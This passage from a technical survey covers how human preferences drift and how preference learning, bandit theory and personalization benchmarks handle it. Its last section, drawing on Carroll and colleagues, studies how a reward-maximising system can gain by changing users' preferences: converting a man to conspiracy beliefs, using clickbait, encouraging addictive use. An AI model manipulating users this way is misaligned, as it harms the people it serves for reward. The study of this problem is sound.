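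−γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(h)

The newest comparisons have full weight, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. It needs no more computation than DPO, and it reduces the influence of old rankings gradually instead of discarding them, as some interactive searches do.

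Suppose developers collect one comparison of the same two answers, A and B, at each of 100 steps. In the first 50 steps, 80% of people prefer A, and in the last 50 only 20% do. The best-fitting probability that people prefer A is the weighted share who chose it.

| γ | Weight on the first 50 steps | Estimated share preferring A | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 50% | 50% | 4 points |
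| 0.99 | 38% | 43% | 4 points |
| 0.95 | 7% | 24% | 6 points |
| 0.7 | almost 0 | 20% | 17 points |

Equal weighting gives an estimate of 50%, which was never the true value. With γ = 0.95, the estimate is about 24%, close to the current 20%. A much smaller γ removes the remaining bias but relies on so few comparisons that the estimate could easily be worse by chance.

Suppose opinion reverses again after training, so that 80% prefer A once more. The trained model is then wrong under either weighting, but the discounted estimate is further off (24%, compared with 50% without discounting) because it followed the previous change more closely. No weighting of the old data can reveal a change that happened after the last comparison.

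Discounting also works the same way whatever caused the change. If a clinic closes and people stop preferring answers that send patients there, the old comparisons lose weight just as they would after a change of taste. This helps a developer who doesn't know the cause. But NS-DPO also reduces the weight of old comparisons that are still correct, and a developer who uses it assumes that a person's latest preferences are the ones that should count.

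### How much drift the guarantee allows

Son and colleagues prove a bound on the model's regret at time T, meaning the average reward of the best policy minus that of the trained one, both scored by the preferences of time T. The proof covers simplified models in which π(a | q) is proportional to exp(φ(q, a) · θ). Here φ is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d adjustable numbers. With high probability,

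regret = Õ(d × B_T^(1/2) × n^(−1/4))

where n is the number of comparisons, B_T limits the total drift, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. If θ*ₜ is the best θ at time t, the assumptions are:

- The features and parameters have limited size, ‖φ‖ ≤ L and ‖θ‖ ≤ W.
- The entries of each θ*ₜ add up to zero, so that only one θ describes the best policy.
- The total drift satisfies Σ ‖θ*ₜ₊₁ − θ*ₜ‖ ≤ B_T, and the developer knows B_T.
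- The responses of π_ref vary in every direction of the feature space, so the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is above zero.
- Every time step supplies at least a minimum number of comparisons and no more than a maximum.

The developer must also set γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT)), which discounts faster when there is more drift.

A developer needs 16 times as much data to halve this bound. With stable rewards, standard methods have a rate of n^(−1/2), so four times as much is enough. Since n grows in proportion to T, the bound shrinks only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of T. If preferences keep changing at a steady speed, collecting data for longer doesn't improve the guarantee.

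Knowing B_T is a strong requirement, because it means knowing in advance how far preferences can have moved. The guarantee also covers only time T, so a model deployed at T and used for another year has no guarantee for that year.

### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues simulated all the changes in preference in these experiments, partly by switching from one reward model to another halfway through the data. They scored each method by its *reward accuracy*, the share of unseen pairs for which the trained model gave the higher implicit reward to the response preferred at T = 101. Guessing would give a reward accuracy of 50%.

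The first test of NS-DPO used artificial data, in which eight parameters stayed constant for 33 steps, moved for the next 33, and then stayed constant again. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 80% for every γ tested from 0.5 to 0.97. The drift totalled about 3.14, so the theorem's formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, which is within that range. A sliding window, which drops every comparison older than a fixed age, ended up about as accurate but took more training steps and was more sensitive to the choice of window length. It worked best with a window of 33 steps, which included only comparisons from the final stable period.

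Son and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on preferences drawn from GlobalOpinionsQA, a dataset of survey questions about world issues and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used preferences from the United States for the first third of the time steps, blended them gradually into those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and used the second country alone for the last third. They kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. NS-DPO scored above 60%, while the methods that ignore time scored around 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt as text, so that ordinary DPO could learn from it, made no meaningful difference.

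UltraFeedback is a collection of prompts with several candidate responses. Here a reward model called PairRM chose the preferred response in the early steps, and another, ArmoRM, chose it from step 51, 66 or 81 onwards. The researchers also varied how often the two disagreed, from 50% to 100% of the training pairs. NS-DPO stayed above 50% throughout, while ordinary DPO did worse as disagreement rose and as the change came later. The weights explain why:

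| Change at step | Share of comparisons from after the change | Share of weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If the two reward models disagree on every pair and the change comes at step 81, four-fifths of the training labels contradict the preferences used in the test. Ordinary DPO learns the old preferences, whereas discounting older labels still gives the new preferences most of the weight.

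The third dataset came from Helpful and Harmless, a set of conversations that includes requests for dangerous advice. Son and colleagues labelled responses first by ArmoRM's helpfulness score and later by its safety score. The gap between NS-DPO and the ordinary methods on this dataset and UltraFeedback was as much as 20 points after sudden changes late in the data, and over 10 points with a gradual change. The published formula for the gradual change is reversed, probably because of a misprint. It jumps to safety at step 33 and shifts gradually back to helpfulness before step 66.

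In the tests with sudden changes on this dataset, NS-DPO had an advantage because the researchers set γ using c, the step at which the preferences changed, which a developer working with real data would not know. They used γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − c), which gives 0.91 for a change at step 50 and 0.77 for one at step 80. These values reduce the weight of comparisons from before the change to less than 1%.

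NS-DPO's advantage also depended on the size of the simulated change. On UltraFeedback, it matched ordinary DPO but did not beat it when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. People in the kidney study changed far fewer than 70% of their answers. The experiments show that discounting helps when most of the old judgements have become wrong. They give less reason to expect a gain under ordinary, slower drift, although discounting did no harm when preferences were stable.

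### Dynamic regret and variation budgets

NS-DPO produces one model for one moment. Much of the theory of changing rewards instead concerns a learner that acts at every step and keeps receiving feedback. The usual measure is *dynamic regret*:

the sum over all steps t of (best expected reward at t − expected reward of the learner's choice at t)

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the single choice that is best overall. Dynamic regret is more demanding because it compares the learner with the best choice at each step, which may keep changing. No learner could do well if everything changed completely at each step, so the theorems assume a limit on the total change, called a *variation budget*, such as B_T above.

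Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, studied a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of d features and the weights drift. Their learner uses only the last w steps. They bounded its regret by a quantity that grows in proportion to

w × B_T + d × T / √w

The w × B_T term accounts for the regret from using outdated data, and d × T / √w for the regret from using too little. Choosing γ in NS-DPO involves the same trade-off. They also proved that no learner can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than d^(2/3) B_T^(1/3) T^(2/3). In their worst case, the weights change to new unknown values at regular intervals, so everything the learner has found out becomes useless.

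*A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) found a flaw in the proof that a well-chosen window reaches this limit, and in a similar proof for discounting. The corrected bounds grow as B_T^(1/4) T^(3/4). Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, give a simpler discounting algorithm whose bound has the same dependence on drift and time. They note that a more complicated method, which restarts when it detects a change, reaches the limit if the available actions stay the same.

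In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) let the effects of actions change as well as the rewards. They define a separate budget for each:

B_r = Σₜ max |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)|

B_p = Σₜ max ‖pₜ₊₁(· | s, a) − pₜ(· | s, a)‖₁

Each maximum is over all states s and actions a. B_r measures how much the rewards change, and B_p how much the probabilities of the next states change. Their algorithm's dynamic regret is at most

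Õ(T^(3/4) × (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) × D × S^(2/3) × A^(1/2))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D is the most steps a good policy would need, on average, to get from one state to another. The bound depends on the two budgets only through their sum, so objective-function drift and environment drift count equally.

Changes in rewards and changes in transitions still have different effects. In *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider tasks that last H steps. They show that the value of taking an action and then following the best policy can change by at most Δ_r + H × Δ_p, where Δ_r and Δ_p are their versions of the reward and transition budgets. The transition budget is multiplied by H because a changed transition can leave the learner in a bad state for the rest of the task, whereas a changed reward matters only when the learner collects it.

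Forgetting is also harder to get right when the dynamics change. A learner that averages old and new rewards gets an estimate somewhere between them, but one that pools old and new transitions may build a model of an environment that never existed, in which some states seem almost impossible to reach. Cheung and colleagues showed that a simple sliding window can fail this way, and fixed the problem by making the algorithm consider a wider range of possible dynamics.

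Mao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for the setting of the 2020 paper. For any learner, there is a changing environment in which its dynamic regret is at least of the order of

S^(1/3) × A^(1/3) × (Δ_r + Δ_p)^(1/3) × D^(2/3) × T^(2/3)

The lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, with the two budgets added together, but a gap remains between the exponents, T^(2/3) and T^(3/4). Its proof changes only the transitions, whereas the 2019 proof changes only the rewards, so either kind of drift alone makes some loss unavoidable.

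Mao and colleagues' algorithm comes close to the lower bound for tasks of fixed length with scheduled restarts that erase everything it has learned. In practice this wastes a lot of experience. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) tests variants that keep some of what the algorithm has learned or restart only when rewards have fallen. These variants cut dynamic regret by up to 91%.

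### After the feedback stops

If the total change is limited and regret grows as T^(3/4), the average regret per step keeps falling. But a frozen model's regret grows in proportion to time for as long as the gap between the model and current preferences lasts.

In the example with answers A and B, training with γ = 0.95 and τ = 0.1 produces a model that gives B about 87,000 times as often as A. When opinion reverses, B suits 20% of people and A would suit 80%, so the model loses 0.6 per step, or 600 over 1,000 steps. Suppose another learner starts from the same data but receives one new comparison per step, keeps discounting older ones, and always gives the answer it estimates to be more popular. Its estimate of A's popularity would typically pass 50% after 13 new comparisons, for a total loss of about 8.

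Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) prove in *PEARL* that the regret of any policy that doesn't adapt grows linearly after a shift in preferences. They tested this by reversing some of the preferences in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. A selector that chose between the responses without further learning scored 0.480, compared with 0.537 for choosing at random.

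A system that keeps learning from users must sometimes give an answer it expects to be worse. Users usually react only to the answer they receive, so a system that always gives B may never find out that A has become more popular. Tracking preferences can be difficult even when a learner can show two options and see which one the user prefers. According to *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023), a learner that doesn't know the number of important shifts can achieve the best possible regret only if the preferences satisfy certain regularity conditions.

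Feedback also arrives late. *PREFER* (2026) tested a system that summarises product reviews for users who care about different aspects of a product. When a simulated user's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, the system's estimates lagged because it received feedback only after each summary. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that tended to keep showing its early choices.

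### Forgetting only what has changed

A user who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. If training discounts all old comparisons equally, it also weakens the evidence that the user wants accuracy. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy therefore designed PEARL to forget selectively.

PEARL selects among responses from language models that stay frozen. It represents each user and response by a list of learned features, and records how much evidence it has for each combination of features. In similar earlier methods, confidence in the predictions could only grow as evidence accumulated. PEARL lowers its confidence when a prediction is much worse than usual for that user, but only for the features involved in the mistake. It then tries more varied responses until its predictions improve. On PRISM with moderate simulated drift, PEARL scored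 4 points more than always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points more than methods that forget everything equally. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) stores a user's preferences in an explicit memory, where the agent can add a new preference or replace an outdated one, such as a favourite drink. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead updates the language model's weights. In one test, the model learned three preferences one after another over 1,500 interactions, without losing the earlier ones. But these preferences were compatible, so the test doesn't show what happens when a new preference contradicts an old one.

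That conflict is hard to avoid in what the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls continual alignment. The survey describes a loss with one term for current preferences and another that keeps the model close to its earlier, tested behaviour. A strong second term protects safeguards that developers still want, but it also slows the correction of behaviour they no longer want, so somebody has to decide which behaviour to keep.

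When people rate behaviour in real time, their standards can shift even within one session. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) therefore compares only ratings given close together, on the assumption that a person's standard is roughly constant over a short period. It then fits a reward model that keeps training the system after the person stops giving feedback, so the result is again a preference snapshot.

*BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) considers a system that is told the user's current weights, though what it is told may be late or wrong. The dynamics stay fixed while the weights and a limit on costs drift, which the paper calls "task drift" to distinguish it from environment drift. By this report's definitions, a changed cost limit is environment drift if it comes from outside and preference drift if the user has become more cautious. BECON estimates the true weights from recent history, and the more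 confident it is in that estimate, the more it overrides the stated weights. It did better than earlier methods on simulated control tasks. In its formal model, however, the observed rewards and costs depend only on states and actions, so the user's statements are the only evidence about the weights. Past statements can help correct a noisy or delayed one, but they can't reveal a change that the user never reports.

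## Chatbot users whose lives change

People rarely tell a chatbot that their preferences have changed. They mention a new job or an illness while asking about something else, and that event may have changed what they want from the chatbot. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer the new preference from the event.

In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive. She now prefers direct frameworks but never says so. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a chatbot that remembers her old preference perfectly will still give her the wrong kind of answer.

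### A fixed reward and a changing user

Li and colleagues describe a user at conversation t by a list of values:

uₜ = (vₜ,₁, …, vₜ,K)

Each value is her current setting for one preference, such as how she likes emotional support to be structured. The list stays the same except when a life event changes some of the values. Her reward for response r in context x is R(x, r; uₜ), where R is fixed and only uₜ changes over time. The chatbot has access to the conversations but not to uₜ, so it has to infer the part of uₜ that matters for its answer.

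In real conversations, researchers can't see uₜ either, so they don't know which answer is right. Li and colleagues therefore use a generator to set what a simulated user wants and when this changes, and a language model writes six months of conversations to match. Each history has about 163,000 tokens (pieces of words), roughly the length of a 400-page book. The generator links related preferences, so one event can change several of them. When it does, a short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences.

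One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, she asks for comfort and responds well to stories. Several events follow, including a fire at the restaurant and a national award, and by November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The model under test must choose from five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, and another is an uplifting story that would have been correct in September. The rest offer reflective questions, quick tips or sympathy.

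The outdated option helps identify the kind of mistake a model makes. If the model's wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, the outdated one would account for 25% of them. A higher share suggests that the model learned the old preference but didn't update it.

### How often events change preferences

To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also named something new they intended to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they said whether they had done it and rated the same six preferences again.

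The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this criterion, 17.5% of the 470 events that were complete or under way changed preferences. The ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average. In the simulation, each life event therefore has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, and each change is to a clearly different value.

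The 17.5% figure depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 45.7% if a two-point move were enough, and 6.6% if four points were required. The participants were also unusual, since 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

A bigger problem is that the calibration leaves out events that participants cancelled or postponed, so it has no comparison group to show how often six ratings would move this much over two weeks anyway. In the kidney study, which wasn't about life events, people's answers to identical questions also varied within two weeks, so some of the 17.5% is probably the same kind of noise. The released data include the cancelled events, so other researchers could check.

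Even taken at face value, the figure suggests that an assistant should usually leave a given preference unchanged after an event. In the events that counted, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved by three points or more, so any one rating moved that much in only about 8% of events, leaving aside events that moved just one rating or all six.

### Keeping only the hard questions

In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that models sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the user's preference, because the right option looks different from the others. They therefore gave each question to five models that could not see the full history, and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This left 4,245 of the 45,006 candidate questions, 59% of which concern a preference that has changed.

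This filter makes the scores hard to interpret. If the reply that best suits the immediate situation is also the correct one, the five models will tend to choose it, and the filter will remove the question. In the remaining questions, the most natural-looking reply is often wrong, so a model that tends to choose it can score below the 20% expected from guessing.

### What the models chose

Ten of the 25 models scored below 20%. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 52.8%. All 25 were less accurate on changed preferences (25.1% on average) than on unchanged ones (27.9%). The outdated option made up 29.2% of wrong answers on average, and more than 25% for every model.

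These differences are consistent but small. The models got about 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of their mistakes had nothing to do with a change. The excess of outdated answers also depends on which language model wrote the conversations:

| Writer of the conversations | Questions | Accuracy on changed minus unchanged preferences | Outdated option's share of wrong answers |
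|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | −2.9 points | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | −2.8 points | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | −2.5 points | 24.6% |

On the largest set, models chose the outdated option about as often as they would if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Their lower accuracy on changed preferences is better evidence because it appears in all three sets.

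When Li and colleagues relaxed the filter to keep every question that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. But the outdated option's share of wrong answers also rose, to 54.3%. The strict filter probably understates the effect because it selects questions in which some other wrong reply is tempting. Forgetting doesn't explain the effect. When the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, the outdated option's share was 47.7%, and the gap between changed and unchanged preferences widened to 5.7 points.

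### One added sentence

The 25 models might have failed simply because the evidence was hard to find in a very long history. Li and colleagues tested this with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 of the questions. They cut each history to the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or expressed the new preference. In another version, the user also stated her new preference outright.

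| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, but the added sentence raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. The models had trouble working out the new preference even when they had all the information they needed.

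The result is clearer for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini 4 Argon. As a control, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox. This barely changed GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, so some of Gemini's 11-point gain may not come from the information in the relevant sentence.

GPT-6 Astra also got half the questions wrong after the user had stated her new preference. It could usually recognise which preference a reply expressed, doing so correctly for 82% of replies in a separate check. Perhaps it gave more weight to the immediate request than to her stated preference. Someone who asks for a quick confidence boost might like quick tips, even if she generally prefers plans. If so, some of the "errors" reflect a reasonable disagreement about how much a general preference should determine a particular reply.

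### Does the event determine the preference?

The test is fair only if a reader could infer the new preference. Li and colleagues showed three annotators the user's profile, her old preference and what she had said about the event, and asked which of the five values described her afterwards. The majority chose the intended value for 52 of 60 questions (86.7%), and all three annotators agreed on it for 42. Where the event was the only evidence of the change, the majority was right 83.3% of the time.

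This shows that the inference is usually natural, but the annotators had an easier task than the models because they knew which preference was in question and which conversation mattered. The models had to infer without that information that a remark about a fire might affect how someone wants to be encouraged. The newer models differ a great deal in this ability. On the 42 questions that all three annotators got right, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra 33.3%.

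Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that real people change in this way. A language model invented each event, the new preferences and the reason for them. The human study determined how often preferences change and by how much, but not which preference follows from which event. A model could do well by sharing the generator's assumptions about, say, what restaurant owners want after a fire.

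Simulated users may also talk differently from real ones. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulated conversations are too uniform and too explicit, and builds its test from 2,500 real ones. But GPT-5.2 wrote the new conversations that called for an update to the model's record of a user, and people checked them, so the changes were still artificial. The best model scored 0.78 out of 1 at making these updates.

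### Why memory tools did not help

Many assistants search a user's history for relevant passages or keep notes instead of rereading all of it. Li and colleagues tried four ways of choosing ten messages from the history, including keyword search, search by similarity of meaning, and taking the latest ten. All four lowered accuracy for each of the five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%.

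The searches looked for text that resembled the question. A request for encouragement before a debate has little in common with a conversation about a fire, so the search ranked that conversation low. Keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% expected from choosing the same number of messages at random.

GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a tool that builds up memories as conversations arrive, and 19.3% when it read the full history. Li and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon take notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference, and then answer from the notes alone. Astra's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 21.5%, and Argon's fell from 58.0% to 42.0%. If a model fails to identify an event as significant when it writes its notes, it may leave out details it needs later.

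Even when a chatbot finds evidence that a user's life has changed, it may not use it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle facts that later events make out of date. In its main example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that she has broken her leg. In cases like this, where the new fact affects the old one only indirectly, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change 69% of the time when asked directly. When a question took the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan, it rejected the assumption only 14% of the time. A memory tool called LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption, but even then its answers nearly always accepted the assumption.

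Chao and colleagues got better results by checking old memories earlier, whenever new information arrives. Their prototype identifies which memories the information affects and marks them as valid, outdated or uncertain. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, above the 55.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without such a tool. Most of the prototype's advantage over Gemini came from rejecting false assumptions. On ordinary requests, such as planning a week's commute, the prototype scored 32% and 43% on the two types of case, compared with Gemini's 71% and 55%.

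Other researchers are also changing what memory tools store. *TransMem* (2026) saves each change of preference as a separate record, so a search can find the change as well as the old and new preferences. According to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), some systems let old memories fade, and others link a user's changing states by cause. Recording causes seems especially useful here, because a link from the fire to the new preference would let the search find that preference.

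### Which kind of drift is this?

The broken leg is clearly environment drift. The user may enjoy cycling as much as ever, but for now she can't do it. An assistant should stop suggesting bike routes but keep the record that she likes cycling, because she will probably want routes again when her leg heals.

The chief executive's case is harder to classify because uₜ lists her preferences but is an input to R, which is fixed. Treating uₜ as part of her circumstances would make every change count as environment drift, but it would only move the change in her tastes from the function to its input. Stigler and Becker similarly kept tastes stable by redefining what people value.

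Whether this is environment drift or objective-function drift again depends on what counts as the outcome. If she always wanted whatever kind of answer suited her circumstances, and now finds direct frameworks more useful because she has less time to think, it is environment drift. If the job has changed her so that she finds Socratic discussion tiresome even when she has a free afternoon, it is objective-function drift, because she values the same answer differently in the same circumstances.

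Both explanations predict the same choice while she is chief executive. If she resigns, she will probably go back to Socratic discussion under the first explanation, but she may not under the second. HorizonBench can't distinguish them because its questions cover only her current preference.

### What a model with fixed parameters can follow

A model with fixed parameters can still respond differently when its context changes. For its next answer, it often doesn't matter whether the user's preferences or circumstances have changed. Suppose a heating controller learned during training that Ben likes 20°C when he is well and 22°C when he has a cold. If he mentions a cold, the controller can choose 22°C without retraining. This works whether we say that his preference has changed or that he always wanted to feel equally warm.

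The controller's parameters fix the link between Ben's cold and his preferred temperature. If he starts to want a cooler room when he has a cold, the controller will get it wrong until he says so. Similarly, a language model may have learned from past data what new parents or new managers tend to want. If what they want changes, the model will draw an outdated conclusion when it reads about a user's promotion. She can correct the error in her own case by saying what she wants, but correcting it for everyone would require retraining on newer comparisons.

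Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, contrast two ways to personalise a reward model. One gives a shared model with fixed parameters a description of the user, so everything depends on how good the description is. The other gives each user her own parameters, which usually require more feedback than one person provides. Their method reduces this requirement by learning K shared reward functions, φ₁ to φ_K, and adjusting only the user's weights on them:

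r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y the response. A few comparisons are enough to set a new user's weights. The method is designed for new users, but the same procedure could presumably adjust the weights for an existing user who has changed her mind. As with stored policies, no choice of weights covers a concern that none of the shared functions measures.

### Revising a preference too readily

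An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and replace a preference that hasn't changed. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this as an important cause of *persona drift*, in which an assistant's picture of its user gradually moves away from what she has told it.

Their method, CORE, gives each possible value v of a preference a probability b(v), and updates it after each message:

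new b(v) ∝ old b(v) × exp(g × Δ(v))

Δ(v) measures how strongly the message supports v, and g, between 0 and 1, controls how much the message counts. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a user likes short answers and 20% sure that she likes detailed ones. While filling in a difficult tax form, she twice asks for more detail, and each request scores one point higher for "detailed" than for "short". With g = 1, the probability that she likes short answers falls to 60% after the first request and 35% after the second, so two requests about one form overturn the assistant's estimate of a well-established preference.

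CORE therefore first checks whether a message should affect the stored preference. It can commit the evidence, defer it as unclear, or ignore it as irrelevant or temporary. Unless it commits the evidence, g is zero and the stored preference stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested CORE on 1,200 simulated conversations. In each, the user establishes preferences, then drops vague or passing hints, and finally the conversation puts pressure on those preferences, for example by appealing to authority or urgency. When evidence conflicted with an established preference, CORE wrongly accepted it 11.6% of the time, about nine percentage points less than the strongest rival. When the pressure came before the user had established any preference, CORE's error rate was 20.9%, compared with 31.6% for the rival. CORE could still follow real changes, accepting explicit, lasting ones immediately and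 tentative ones once the user had confirmed them.

This caution could make CORE worse at the task that Li and colleagues set. A life event that only suggests a new preference is weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE may adapt slowly to changes that users express weakly. CORE also keeps no permanent store of deferred evidence, so it might never combine hints scattered over several months. The conversations can't show when a real user has changed her mind, because their writers decided in advance when preferences would change.

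Assistants may need some of this caution, because models readily invent facts about their users. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a person and asked for things like a gift suggestion or a description of the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person were based on a stereotype or on nothing at all. The rate was 59% for apartment descriptions, which invite invention, and 27% for gift suggestions. In a small pilot with two simulated users, the models that accumulated such guesses fastest almost never removed them, but they had been instructed to preserve earlier entries.

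Memory can make an assistant personalise its answers too much, even when the facts it remembers are right. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested for irrelevant personal references, repetition and flattery, and found that adding a memory tool lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

HorizonBench includes questions about unchanged preferences, so a model that revised everything would lose points on them. But while it counts outdated answers, it doesn't separately measure how often a model wrongly assumes a preference has changed. It also makes the model choose one of five replies, whereas a real assistant could ask the user first.

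*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 cases in which asking is often the best response, because the user's history doesn't show what she wants now. Her preference may depend on a situation she hasn't mentioned, or she may keep going back and forth. An assistant can ask, give an answer for each possibility, or suggest something that is easy to undo. The five models tested were better at recognising such conflicts than at asking a useful question about them. The assistant could ask the restaurant owner in one line whether she would like a story or a plan, and her reply would be the kind of explicit statement that helped GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

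## An assistant that changes what its user wants

So far, users' preferences have changed for reasons outside the system, and the system has had to catch up. But a system that deals with the same person every day can also change what that person wants. In the office, for example, Ben might get used to a cooler room. At the best compromise, x = 1, Ana and Ben's average discomfort is 1 per day. If a controller holds the room at Ana's ideal of 18°C, x = 0, the average rises to 2. But suppose that after ten days of this Ben comes to prefer 18°C too, and the average falls to zero from then on. Over any period longer than 20 days, holding the room at 18°C then causes less total discomfort than the compromise, so a controller that minimises total discomfort will do it and change Ben's preference in the process.

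Ben ends up comfortable, although he might have objected if asked at the start. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally modelled this problem and compared eight answers to what such a system should maximise.

### A person with several reward functions

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, dynamics and one reward function. The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues adds a set of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ covers everything about a person that affects her judgements, including her beliefs and mood as well as her preferences, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The dynamics give the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together:

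P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action a can therefore change θ. Any of the reward functions can also score any step, even one taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. This fits how people think, since someone can object today to being manipulated next year, even if she knows she would be happy about it by then.

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a man conspiracy content. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. After a step without it, he goes back to his original self. His two selves score the system's actions like this:

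| | Show the content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | −100 | 10 |
| Converted self | 100 | −100 |

No policy is best by both reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. Somebody has to decide which self's reward function to use at each step before anyone can work out the best policy.

### Scoring each step by the current self

One option is to score each step with the reward function the man has at that moment, and maximise the total over H steps:

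R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + … up to step H − 1

Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. H is the system's horizon. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks roughly maximise real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

The man starts as his original self, so showing the content costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at every later one.

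| Horizon | Always show the content | Never show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Compared with doing nothing, the system loses 110 at the first step and gains 90 at each later one. Two later steps more than make up the loss, so if the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy is to convert the man and keep him converted.

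Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for deterministic problems with two reward functions, where the person can't change back. Suppose that some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy could earn without causing it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward causes the change. The system gives up reward once to change the person, then gains reward at every later step. The theorem holds whether or not the person would approve of the change.

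Real-time reward can even favour an action that both selves reject. In another of the paper's examples, the original self gives 5 to doing nothing and 0 to influence, while the changed self gives 25 and 20, so both would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by moving the person into a state in which he scores both actions higher.

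The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so reward functions fitted separately to each self's comparisons can't show that the two selves use the same scale. Without a shared scale, we can't conclude that a person who scores everything 20 points higher is happier.

Another possible reply is that the original self should have scored conspiracy content much lower, because he would spend many steps as a conspiracy theorist. If he lowered the score in proportion to the horizon, the system would not convert him. But the converted self could respond by raising his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end.

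A shorter horizon removes the incentive in this example, but some kinds of influence bring an immediate reward. Clickbait wins attention now and leaves users disillusioned later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will use it. A system that plans further ahead will save it for the last step, when any later disappointment falls outside its horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon also lets a system learn slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive use.

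### Scoring every step by the first self

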